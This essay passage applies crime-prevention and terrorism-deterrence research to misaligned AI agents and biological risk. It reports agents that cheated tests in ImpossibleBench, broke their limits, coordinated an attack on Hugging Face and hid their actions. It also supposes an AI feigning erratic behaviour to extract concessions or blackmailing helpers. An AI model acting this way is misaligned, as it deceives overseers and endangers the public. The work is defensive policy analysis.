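In 2003 Clarke and Derek Cornish published a list of 25 techniques, five for each of five aims. UNODC's *25 Opportunity reducing techniques*, a United Nations teaching sheet, reprints it. The aims differ a good deal in how much thought they require of an offender, though Cornish and Clarke didn't sort them that way.

| Aim | Techniques | Example | Must the offender weigh consequences? |
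|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets, control access, screen exits, deflect offenders, control tools and weapons | Steering column locks | No, if the barrier holds |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship, assist natural surveillance, reduce anonymity, use place managers, strengthen formal surveillance | Neighbourhood watch | Yes, unless someone intervenes in time |
| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets, remove targets, identify property, disrupt markets, deny benefits | Unmarked bullion trucks | Sometimes |
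| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration, avoid disputes, reduce arousal and temptation, neutralise peer pressure, discourage imitation | Separate stands for rival football fans | No |
| Remove excuses | Set rules, post instructions, alert conscience, assist compliance, control drugs and alcohol | Litter bins | No, but some techniques need a conscience |

Reducing rewards can work whether or not the offender thinks ahead. A shop that empties its till at night leaves a burglar no cash to steal. An ink tag that ruins a stolen coat prevents the theft only if the thief thinks ahead to wearing or selling it. Cameras can also work in both ways. A camera deters a thief who worries about arrest, and it can stop one who doesn't if a guard is watching the screen and arrives before he leaves.

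### The dispute over irrational offenders

The earliest versions of the list covered only effort, risk and reward, because they treated the offender as someone making a choice. Keith Hayward objected in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents* (2007) that this leaves out expressive crime, which people commit for the feeling it gives them. Someone who starts a fight out of rage or steals a car for the thrill is not weighing the gain against the penalty. Hayward thought that consumer culture was making people more impulsive, and that situational measures would therefore miss a growing share of offenders.

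Graham Farrell replied in 2010 that situational crime prevention had never required offenders to calculate carefully. Offenders make quick, limited choices with poor information, and even an angry person chooses whom to hit and with what. He also argued that situational measures had reduced violent and expressive crimes as well as theft.

Farrell is right about measures that physically obstruct offenders. A speed hump slows a furious driver as well as a calm one. Hayward's criticism is stronger against measures that rely on fear of arrest, and the danger may even attract someone seeking a thrill. Situational crime prevention can therefore work without assuming that offenders are rational, although some of its techniques depend on that assumption.

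Before the 2003 list appeared, Richard Wortley had made a different criticism, that a setting can supply the motive for a crime as well as the opportunity. He described four ways this happens. Something in the setting, such as an open door, can prompt a crime. Other people can pressure someone to join in. Vague rules, or the sight of others getting away with something, can make offending seem permitted. Frustration or crowding can provoke it. In Wortley's account, the setting first makes a person more willing to offend, and the opportunities and risks then affect whether he does.

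This matters for the incentive argument, which takes an AI's values as given. If Wortley is right about AI systems too, the setting can change S, the value of cooperating, or lead the AI to consider a harmful plan it otherwise would not have.

Cornish and Clarke accepted part of this criticism, and in 2003 they added reducing provocations to their list. They also distinguished three kinds of offender. Predators arrive with a motive and look for an opportunity, mundane offenders commit minor crimes when they can excuse them, and provoked offenders react to a situation. A patient, power-seeking AI is closest to a predator. Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents look more like provoked offenders, since Anthropic found no sign that the agents in its own incidents had goals beyond the assigned task.

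### Provocations in an AI agent's work

Wortley's four categories fit those incidents well. Many of the tasks could not be completed by permitted means, which is a frustration even if the agent feels nothing. Agents on the message board cited what their peers were doing, and earlier agents left notes that newcomers could follow to join in. Some instructions left it unclear what was off limits.

An experiment suggests that removing such provocations can help. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted their written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. On the larger software tasks, strictly telling GPT-5 not to cheat reduced cheating only from about two-thirds of tasks to just over half. When the agent could also stop and flag the problem for a person, the rate fell to about a tenth. The instruction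 removed an excuse for cheating, and the option to flag the problem made it easier to comply, much as a litter bin makes it easier not to litter. The drop is large for such a small change, though GPT-5 is now an old model and special-casing a test is far less serious than attacking a stranger's computer.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are impossible. It breaks its limits on 20% of the impossible tasks and 1% of the others, for a total of 20 + 9 = 29 breaches. If giving the agent a way to report failure cuts the rate on impossible tasks to 4%, the total falls to 4 + 9 = 13 without stronger barriers or a greater threat of punishment.

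Developers could also check that tasks have a permitted solution, state which systems are off limits, and filter what agents pass to one another. They can't remove every provocation, because customers want agents to attempt hard problems and nobody knows in advance which ones are solvable. Evaluators also need impossible tasks to see how agents react, so they should run those tests where agents can't reach real targets. Clearer tasks are only a partial remedy, as the runs with complete instructions in AISI's hacking exercise showed.

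### Whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

The most common objection to situational crime prevention is displacement, in which a blocked offender switches to another target, method, time or place. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) describes the conventional view that physical barriers only suppress an impulse, which will come out on another occasion and perhaps do more harm.

In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers tested whether situational measures displace crime. Of the more than 200 evaluations they started with, 102 allowed some check on displacement. These contained 574 observations, because one project might look for changes in both place and method. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the project had protected, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

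The 26% doesn't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened somewhere else. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each observation was consistent with displacement or diffusion, and the resulting figures are only a general guide. To estimate how much crime moved, researchers need figures for the protected area, a nearby area and a comparison area further away. Bowers and Shane Johnson had developed a measure for this:

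displacement quotient = change in (nearby ÷ comparison) / change in (protected ÷ comparison)

If burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area, rise from 100 to 110 nearby, and stay at 1,000 in the comparison area, then nearby burglaries rise by 0.01 as a share of the comparison figure and protected-area burglaries fall by 0.04. The quotient is therefore −0.25, which means that burglars have moved a quarter of the prevented crime. A quotient below −1 would mean that the project had increased crime overall, and a positive one would indicate diffusion. Guerette and Bowers had enough data to calculate the quotient for 13 of the 102 evaluations. Where crime moved to nearby places, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction.

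David Weisburd and colleagues (2006) designed a study in Jersey City to test for displacement. Police concentrated on one area known for drug dealing and another known for prostitution, while observers watched the surrounding streets. Crime did not simply move to those streets, which tended to improve as well. In West Germany, motorcycle thefts fell by about 99,000, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell.

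These results are encouraging, but they concern offenders with habits, limited time and a part of town they know, so moving elsewhere takes effort. An AI agent can try another website within seconds, and agents in the 2026 incidents often changed route when people blocked them. Diffusion is also less likely with such an agent. One explanation for diffusion is that burglars don't know exactly where the extra patrols end, so they avoid a wider area than the police are covering. An agent that tries every option in turn soon finds out which ones are blocked.

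### Airport screening and hijacking

US airlines suffered dozens of hijacking attempts in the worst years around 1970. Some hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, some wanted a ransom and some had political demands. The psychiatrist David Hubbard, who interviewed imprisoned hijackers for *The Skyjacker* (1971), described many of them as disturbed people acting out a fantasy. From January 1973, US airports had to screen every passenger and search all hand luggage.

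The economist William Landes estimated the effect of mandatory screening in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (1978). Using data up to 1972, he measured how the rate of hijacking varied with the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of the sentence. He then projected how many hijackings there would have been from 1973 to 1976 without mandatory screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. There were 11 hijackings in those years, and he estimated that there would otherwise have been between 41 and 67 more. The extra security cost about $194 million over the four years, not counting passengers' time.

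Screening may not account for the whole fall in hijackings, because in February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed that each would prosecute hijackers or send them back, which made Cuba a much less attractive destination. The fall also doesn't show how much of screening's effect came from deterrence, since the number of hijackings is the same whether the metal detectors persuaded someone to stay at home or screeners took his gun at the gate. Taking the gun doesn't depend on deterrence, so screening could have stopped even the most confused of Hubbard's hijackers.

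In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler used quarterly records of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how each new policy affected several types of attack together, including those terrorists might switch to. Hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, but other hostage-takings, such as kidnappings, increased. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials, who were easier to reach outside, increased.

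In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero studied 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003, with the fullest information on 828 from before 1986. New attempts became less likely after screening was tightened, and fewer people tried to divert aircraft to Cuba once Cuba had made hijacking a crime. But when they analysed terrorists and other hijackers separately, the policies had a statistically significant effect only on those who were not terrorists. Attempts also increased after a run of successful hijackings, but not after a run of failed ones.

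The two studies disagree somewhat about terrorists, because Enders and Sandler found that terrorist hijackings fell as well. The studies used different records and methods, and the lack of a significant effect in the later one doesn't prove that there was none. Screening doesn't look like a general deterrent to terrorism in either study. It seems to have worked best on people who specifically wanted an aircraft, such as a man trying to get to Havana, because they had few substitutes. An organisation that wanted hostages could find them elsewhere.

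How far an AI would switch to other plans therefore depends on what it wants from the biological one. An AI that wants leverage over its developers has many other ways to get it, and would resemble the organisation. An AI fixated on a task that seems to need a particular biological product has fewer substitutes, though it may still try many suppliers. The finding about successful hijackings also applies, because agents can copy each other's methods much faster than hijackers could. A defence that makes the first attempt fail may prevent later ones, even by agents that would never have noticed the defence.

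### From an AI agent to a biological harm

A biological attack has to pass through several settings, which can have their own controls. The table gives one or two examples of controls for each setting.

| Setting | Example of a measure | Aim | Effect on a system that ignores consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Limits on which biological software an agent can use; a way to report failure | Effort, provocations, excuses | Can stop or avert an attempt |
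| Suppliers | Checks on orders and customers | Effort, risk | A refusal blocks; a record only helps investigators |
| Laboratories | Staff who question unexplained work | Effort, risk | Blocks if staff can halt the work |
| Detection | Warnings shared between companies | Risk | Helps if someone acts in time |
| Public health | Early warning, protective equipment, vaccines | Reward | Limits harm without preventing the attempt |

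*Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, 2026) proposes nine measures of this kind. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, with safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems. One expands the screening of customers and of the products they could use to make a biological weapon. Two detect misuse by monitoring AI models in real time and sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. The other three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks. RAND designed the measures to stop people who use AI to build a weapon, so they apply to an AI acting on its own only where it would have to take the same steps. The strategy concentrates on preventing a release and covers only events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, so a clumsy attack that killed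 thousands would fall outside its scope.

Limits on tools matter more as agents become able to use specialist software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents and found that they could carry out initial interactions with such tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who control access properly. Because this would reward developers, it would work whatever an agent thought about risk. But access controls have a large gap. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of the nine-measure strategy, says her team found it cheap and easy to strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

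An agent's requests for more permissions can also reveal a problem before the agent reaches a supplier. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* recommends logging these requests, along with changes to the agent's plan and departures from its original task, because steps that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. Logs are particularly useful for a provoked agent, because they may show it forming a harmful plan after repeated failures.

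*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving suppliers a tamper-evident record of how someone designed a genetic sequence, signed by the hardware that ran the software. This applies one of the 25 techniques, reducing anonymity. It wouldn't deter a system with no fear of discovery, but a supplier could still block that system's order if it arrived without a record. Berke and colleagues think the technology is ready. The larger obstacles are that nobody runs the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions have few people to read the records.

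Persistent agents are easier to detect if organisations pool what they know. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes an attacker who tries several AI models, asks several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Suppose each supplier reports a customer after three odd requests, and an agent makes one odd request to each of ten suppliers. No supplier would report it, but a shared register would show all ten requests. Displacement helps defenders here because each change of route leaves another record. A patient planner would be harder to detect this way, because it would make fewer attempts and spread them out.

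RAND also matches its measures to the attacker. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), RAND sorts attackers into six profiles and finds a trade-off between how easily they can be deterred and how easily they can be disrupted. Ideologically driven groups, for example, are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt, while states are hard to disrupt but easier to deter. A non-strategic AI would be hard to disrupt and hard to deter if it had the technical skill of a well-funded programme but cared as little about consequences as a fanatic. Defence would then depend more on the monitoring and outbreak response measures.

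None of RAND's groups of measures is mainly about reducing provocations or removing excuses, which is understandable in a strategy against people who already want a weapon. For AI agents, those two aims fall largely to the developers who write the tasks. RAND warns that several of its measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and ScholarPeer reports that the hardest would take more than four years to build. Developers can give an agent a way to report an impossible task without waiting for other countries to act or for those measures to be built.

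## Lessons from deterring terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American officials and scholars concluded that no threat could deter terrorists who were ready to die. The 2002 US National Security Strategy stated that traditional deterrence "will not work against a terrorist enemy". Suicide attacks worldwide rose from 41 in the 1980s to 100 in the 1990s and 174 between 2000 and 2003. A bomber who expects to die has already accepted the worst penalty a state can threaten, which makes him one of the closest human parallels to a reckless AI system.

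*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) identifies three reasons sceptics give for doubting that terrorists can be deterred: terrorists are irrational, so the threat of punishment doesn't influence them; they care so much about their cause that no punishment outweighs it; and they lack a "return address", so a state can't find them to punish them. A non-strategic AI could present the same problems, including the last one if it ran on machines that nobody had traced.

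Trager and Zagorcheva answer the claim that terrorists are too irrational to deter by arguing that deterrence requires only that they give some weight to what they stand to lose. Terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that serve those goals, and they have worked with people whose beliefs they reject when that was useful. The lack of a credible threat may also have led to the September 11 attacks. The United States retaliated militarily only three times for some 2,400 anti-American incidents between 1983 and 1998, and Osama bin Laden may have seen the US withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as signs of weakness.

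### Different people in one network

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked RAND how the United States could threaten what terrorists hold dear. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, Davis and Jenkins (2002) called deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism, a line sceptics often quote. They were arguing for a wider range of methods, from buying people off to crushing one group as a warning to others. They thought bin Laden was probably beyond deterrence, but he depended on lieutenants, recruiters, suppliers, preachers and financiers. A rich financier, for example, had a lot to lose, including his family and reputation.

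Davis and Jenkins therefore ask when a particular measure might stop a particular person from doing a particular thing. They also distinguish terrorists who want the struggle itself from those with practical political aims. They recommend eliminating or isolating the first kind, who will find a new cause if they win the old one. Terrorists with political aims may stop once they achieve them, so a state can combine pressure with concessions. The study offers a framework and some historical judgement, but it doesn't test whether the measures work. Davis and Jenkins admit that finding ways to apply pressure is the easy part. Many of the firmer measures they list would have needed Saudi Arabia, Egypt or other governments to act.

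The timing of a threat matters as well as whom it targets. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that the 2001 attacks took about five years to prepare, and that a threat can be milder if it applies near the start. Suppose an attack is worth 100 to a supporter and the state has a 50% chance of catching him. On the last day, when the attack has an 80% chance of success, it is worth 80 to him, so the penalty must exceed 160 to deter him. At the planning stage, when the chance of success is 10%, a penalty of just over 20 is enough. But early preparations are harder to detect.

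This reasoning assumes the supporter thinks about the whole plan from the start. A myopic AI considers only its next step, so the plan's poor prospects would not discourage it, but an early barrier could still stop it.

### Threatening a cause

Some terrorists will risk anything for their political goals. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a state can still deter them by threatening the goals themselves, provided it could accept some of what they want. The state can do this without finding every member, for instance by sending aid to the government they are fighting or blocking their fundraising. The most committed groups should be the most sensitive to such threats, because they care most about the cause.

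The main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim autonomy in the southern Philippines. Government troops overran its main base in 2000, but it went on fighting, so danger to its members was not enough to stop it. It had let foreign militants train in its camps, including members of Jemaah Islamiah, the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing. But autonomy mattered more to the MILF than a global war. After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to list it as a terrorist organisation, while peace talks still offered the possibility of some autonomy. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence about kidnappers in its own territory.

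The governments used force against another group, Abu Sayyaf. In 2002 about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation that killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and continued its bombings.

The MILF is a good test in that it had helped al-Qaeda before, so its later restraint was probably not just a lack of interest. But the comparison with Abu Sayyaf is weak, because Abu Sayyaf was much smaller and mainly wanted ransom money. Even after the MILF's promise, the American ambassador was still warning in October 2003 that the group's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the MILF cut its ties with Jemaah Islamiah.

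An AI fixated on its task values that task much as a terrorist values a cause. A developer could cancel the task whenever the agent broke its limits, which would threaten something the agent values more than its own survival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face responded to this kind of risk when they thought an action might spoil their tests, although some also tried to hide what they had done. The threat won't deter an agent that already believes it can't complete the task honestly. Trager and Zagorcheva treat deterrence as a bargain, and such an agent gains nothing by staying within its limits unless it earns credit for reporting the problem.

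No bargain is possible with a group that wants exactly the opposite of what the state wants. Trager and Zagorcheva think only parts of al-Qaeda fit this description. Such a group may stop attacking for a while to prepare something larger, and officials may mistake the lull for successful deterrence. A patient AI might also pause its attacks to prepare a larger one.

### Attackers who fear failure

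Foreign Policy In Focus' *Probing for Soft Spots in a Terrorist's Irrational Armor* quotes Barry Pavel and Matthew Kroenig, who argue that suicide bombers may accept death but still not want to die for nothing. They think a state can discourage even suicide attacks by persuading terrorists that an attack will probably fail, or that success will bring them little. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence for the post-9/11 era* reports that a book by Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker credits the two men with helping to develop the first US government-wide strategy for deterring terrorist networks.

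A bomber may have no fear of death, but a failed attack still wastes a trained member of his organisation and embarrasses its leaders. In the incentive argument's rule, L, the loss from failure, could therefore still be 20 for the organisation. The leaders decide whether to send him, so their L is the one that matters. Davis and Jenkins likewise found that hardened terrorists dislike operational risk. They add that a defence that fails often may still deter a good deal if it fails at random, whereas one with a known gap may deter nobody. A defence that fails at random works against a group that loses something on every attempt, but it would hardly work against agents like the Gemini ones, which lost nothing when a request failed.

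Denial has a mixed record. The psychologist Ariel Merari told the US Congress that suicide attacks on Israeli forces in Lebanon fell sharply after 1985 because Israeli precautions were defeating most of them. However, Israel also withdrew from most of Lebanon that year, which left fewer soldiers to attack. Al-Qaeda kept trying to destroy airliners in 2006 and 2009 despite heavy security, perhaps because a success would have brought so much attention.

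Trager and Zagorcheva note that terrorists chose the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because buildings in the Middle East were better protected. They count this as a partial success for defence, because terrorism is less rewarding when terrorists have to attack less valuable targets, but the two bombings still killed more than 200 people.

In *Deterring Rational Fanatics*, Alex Wilner argues that deterrence can guide counterterrorism but can't solve every problem. Besides punishment and denial, he proposes delegitimisation, which means attacking the beliefs that make violence seem justified. A well-known case is Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, an Egyptian whose writings al-Qaeda had used to defend its killings. In 2007 he published a book from prison that condemned such killings. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, took it seriously enough to write a book in reply,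 though he also suggested that the prison authorities were behind it.

Delegitimisation might have little effect on a misaligned AI in the middle of a task, since warnings about harm rarely stopped Mythos 5. The alignment training that reduced biased reasoning in Anthropic's models is a closer equivalent to delegitimisation. Moral argument may be more useful with people whose help an AI would need, since they might refuse once they understood what they were doing.

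### Organisations and lone attackers

Much of the case for deterring terrorists therefore depends on organisations, whose leaders make plans even if the bombers they send are reckless. Robert Pape's *Dying to Win* (2005) argues that groups adopted suicide attacks to coerce democracies and kept using them because they worked.

Max Abrahms disputes how strategic terrorist groups are. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he found that 28 groups had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy objectives. He later argued that many members join for comradeship and that groups often reject compromises that would give them much of what they say they want. If he is right, threatening a group's political goals will often fail to deter it. Deterrence by denial is less vulnerable to this objection, because a group that fights for comradeship or status can still lose both if its attacks keep failing.

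The agents that attacked Hugging Face resembled a terrorist organisation in that some of them sacrificed their own runs for the group. Threatening individual agents would have achieved little, but convincing the coordinating agent earlier that the attack was useless might have stopped much of it.

An erratic or confused AI acting alone is more like a person who attacks in a crisis. Terrorist groups can screen out unstable recruits, but nobody screens lone attackers. The resemblance is loose, since many lone attackers plan carefully. *Bombing Alone* (2014), a study of 119 lone-actor terrorists by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, found a history of mental illness in about a third of them. In about 64% of cases, the attacker had told friends or family that he intended to attack.

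People close to a lone attacker may therefore be able to intervene even if no threat would deter him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face told no human about the attack, but their messages and written reasoning could have served as the same kind of warning.

### Leaders who do not calculate

Strategists had argued about irrational opponents long before 2001. Schelling saw that a reputation for losing control can protect someone from threats, and he also described how to use it to make them. If one of two people in a rowing boat says he will drown them both unless the other rows, the other probably won't believe him, but once he starts rocking the boat, the danger is real even though neither wants to drown.

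President Richard Nixon tried something similar over Vietnam. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert. He hoped Soviet leaders would think he might do something reckless and would press North Vietnam to make peace, but they did not.

An AI that wanted concessions could also pretend to be erratic. To work out whether it was pretending, its developers could look at how it responds to its chances of success. A pretender has no reason to carry out an attack it knows is hopeless, whereas a truly erratic system might still try. Biological defences would therefore weaken a pretender's threat, and would still block some attacks if the AI really was erratic.

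Lebow and Stein (1989) argue in *Rational Deterrence Theory* that the theory misdescribes ordinary leaders as well as reckless ones. In their view, it assumes that challengers are rational, take risks to make gains, face no domestic constraints and can tell whether they are attacking or defending. They argue that case studies contradict all of these assumptions. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 fits their criticism. The ruling generals faced economic crisis and protests at home, did not expect Britain to fight, and believed they were recovering their own territory.

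The assumption about gains matters because many people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Someone choosing between a certain loss of 10 and a 50% chance of losing 25 may take the gamble, even though it loses 12.5 on average. A leader about to lose power may gamble on war in the same way. If an AI copied this habit from human writing, the prospect of being replaced might make it more willing to attack than the usual rule predicts.

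Lebow later went further, calling deterrence an inherently and seriously flawed strategy that reformulating the theory was unlikely to fix. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal had replied to the case studies in 1989. They pointed out that historians who study crises mostly see deterrence fail, because a threat that works often prevents the crisis. They added that the theory does not predict that every threat will work, since an attacker who expects the gains to outweigh the punishment should go ahead.

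Their first point is persuasive, but the second can make the theory hard to disprove, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by supposing the attacker wanted the prize more than people had realised. Robert Jervis took a middle position. He documented leaders' misperceptions at length, but held that deterrence can work with "much less than full rationality".

AI researchers can replay an incident with and without a threat, which approximates an experiment historians cannot run, such as repeating the lead-up to the 1982 Falklands invasion with a clearer British warning. Researchers can then count the cases in which a threat prevented an attack, which are missing from the historical record. This gives them a better chance of settling whether deterrence works on a particular model than historians have of settling whether it works on governments.

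### The people an AI depends on

States sometimes influence a group they can't reach by threatening someone who can control it. *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial* (Kirchofer, 2017) describes Israel's use of this method, called indirect deterrence. Turkey used it in 1998 against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), whose leader, Abdullah Öcalan, was living in Syria. Turkey moved troops to the border and threatened to attack Syria, which had much more to lose than the PKK did. Syria then expelled Öcalan.

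An AI may have no family, community or reputation to threaten, but until it can run its own computers and laboratories, it will depend on people who have something to lose.

| Party | What it could lose | What the law or a customer could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Money, permission to sell, reputation | Safeguards, tests and prompt reports of incidents | May hide incidents |
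| Operator running the agents | Contracts, access to the model | Clear limits and someone watching | May be anonymous |
| Supplier or laboratory | Licence, customers, public funding | Checks on orders and on who placed them | May not know an AI is involved |
| Human helper | Liberty, career, health | Refusing and reporting suspicious requests | Easy to deceive or replace |

Deterring these people lowers the AI's real chance of success, p, whatever the AI thinks about risk. Suppose a plan needs an operator, a supplier and a laboratory worker each to let something pass, and each does so half the time. If their decisions are independent, the plan gets through 12.5% of the time. If the threat of losing a licence or a job makes each of them careful enough to let it pass only 20% of the time, the figure falls to 0.8%. This blocks the AI rather than deterring it, though an AI that weighs its chances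 might also give up once it noticed the lower odds.

A disease can also infect the people who help to release it. Davis and Jenkins proposed publicising the danger that a biological attack on the United States would spread to the Middle East, so that terrorists' supporters would fear for their own families. They called the idea controversial and recommended studying how people would react before trying it. The risk of infection should matter to a laboratory worker whom an AI tries to recruit, even if it doesn't matter to the AI.

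Companies are probably easier to deter than terrorists, because they keep accounts and expect to stay in business. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 5 and cuts the chance of a serious incident from 4% to 1%. A fine of 100 gives the developer little reason to buy the safeguard, which would save only 3 in expected fines. A fine of 200 would make it worthwhile, because the expected saving would be 6. But if regulators discover only half of all incidents, that saving falls to 3, which is less than the safeguard costs.

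Fines are also limited by what a company can pay, and no company can pay for a pandemic that costs trillions of dollars. This is a reason to impose penalties for missing safeguards or unread logs, before any harm has happened or while it is still small. The American rules on synthetic DNA already penalise researchers this way.

### Where indirect deterrence fails

People can't respond to a threat if they don't know it applies to them. A technician who believes she is working for an ordinary start-up has no reason to fear a law against helping a rogue AI. Duties to check customers and their purposes partly address this problem by requiring her employer to ask questions even when it suspects nothing, though an AI could still deceive an employer who asks.

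An AI could also keep looking until somebody agrees to help. If each person it approaches has a 2% chance of helping, the chance of finding at least one helper among 20 people is about 33%. But if half of those who refuse also report the request, and the first report ends the plan, the chance falls to about 4%, however many people the AI approaches. Rewarding people for reporting, or making it easy to report, may therefore achieve more than a heavier penalty for helping.

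Someone who has already helped a misaligned AI is harder to influence. The AI might blackmail him, or he might realise too late what he has done. If he expects prison whatever he does next, he has little reason to stop. Offering leniency to people who come forward early would give him a reason, provided he believed the offer.

Davis and Jenkins wanted the United States to threaten any state or group that merely tolerated terrorists' efforts to get weapons of mass destruction, and to act on weaker evidence. The same approach to AI would mean punishing developers for any serious incident, however careful they had been. This might make developers more cautious, but it would also encourage them to hide incidents that other developers need to know about. Punishing concealment and neglect, while protecting developers who report promptly, would avoid some of that harm.

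There is also a moral objection. *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* argues that measures to deter terrorists may work in theory but conflict with core American values. Threatening terrorists' relatives is an obvious example, and Davis and Jenkins themselves suggested withholding travel and business privileges from families. Holding developers and suppliers responsible for their own precautions is much easier to defend, because they can avoid the penalty by doing their jobs properly.

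The missing return address problem can also recur. Investigators may not know whom to threaten if someone is running an open-weight model privately. A government that develops AI in secret may be able to ignore foreign courts. An AI running on computers it had broken into would have no operator to deter, but the owners of those computers would have their own reasons to remove it once they knew it was there.

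## Whether an erratic system could carry out a biological attack

An AI that nobody can deter, either directly or through the people it depends on, is only as dangerous as what it can get done. A biological attack is a long project that includes physical work, and a serious mistake at any stage can ruin it. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that a system too erratic to deter is also too erratic to succeed.

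Suppose a project has 50 steps, each dependent on the one before, and an AI gets each step right with probability r. If a single error ruins the project, the chance of finishing is r⁵⁰. The number 50 is only an illustration.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

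An agent that is 95% reliable at each step would look dependable to anyone watching a few steps, but it would finish the whole project only 8% of the time. Real agents might do worse, since Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become more scattered as tasks get longer. But an agent that is 99% reliable at each step would finish 61% of the time, so a gain of four percentage points would remove much of the reassurance that the 8% figure offers.

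### Why attacks have been rare

For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. By her count, the 2001 anthrax letters were the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to kill anyone.

Biological weapons are hard to make, and professionals also consider them bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a disease spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating his own side first would reveal the plan. For almost any practical aim, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable.

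The difficulty of a biological attack would hinder an AI as well as a person, but its drawbacks deter only those who compare weapons before choosing one. Biological attacks have therefore been rare partly because potential attackers weighed these drawbacks, which a non-strategic AI might not do. The size of this effect is unknown, because nobody can count the people who considered a biological attack and chose another weapon.

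It is also uncertain how difficult an attack would be. Two of Olvera's experts estimated how many Americans have the skill and access to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, while Michael Montague, who factored in hundreds of days of unsupervised work, put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one stage of the work is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. An AI would have thousands of suitable people to try to recruit or deceive if Sharkey is right, but would struggle to find even one if Montague is.

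### Aum Shinrikyo

The largest known biological weapons programme outside government belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo*, largely from interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of their research, summarises their findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

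Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had relevant scientific training, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 but apparently harmed nobody.

Much of the failure came from how the cult worked. Its members had short attention spans and neglected technical problems, and some of them pursued science-fiction weapons. When police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities. It restarted the programme in 1992, seemingly on Asahara's whim. It also went ahead with attacks even though its own tests had given no sign that its product worked.

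Bleek thinks this bungling contributed as much to the failure as the inherent difficulty of the task did. He adds that the cult would have faced several more problems even if it had solved the one that probably stopped it, much as in the calculation with 50 dependent steps.

Aum was still dangerous despite its disorder. The cult kept attempting biological attacks for years, and after its biological weapons failed it relied on chemical ones, killing people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. After one of the earlier biological attempts, neighbours complained of a foul smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

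An AI might also avoid some of Aum's mistakes. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, told 80,000 Hours that current systems could help an attacker avoid several of the publicly documented errors. He disputes the common view that tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from laboratory work, will keep AI from being much help. In early 2025, an OpenAI model scored about 45% on a virology troubleshooting test, while experts answering questions in their own specialities scored 22%.

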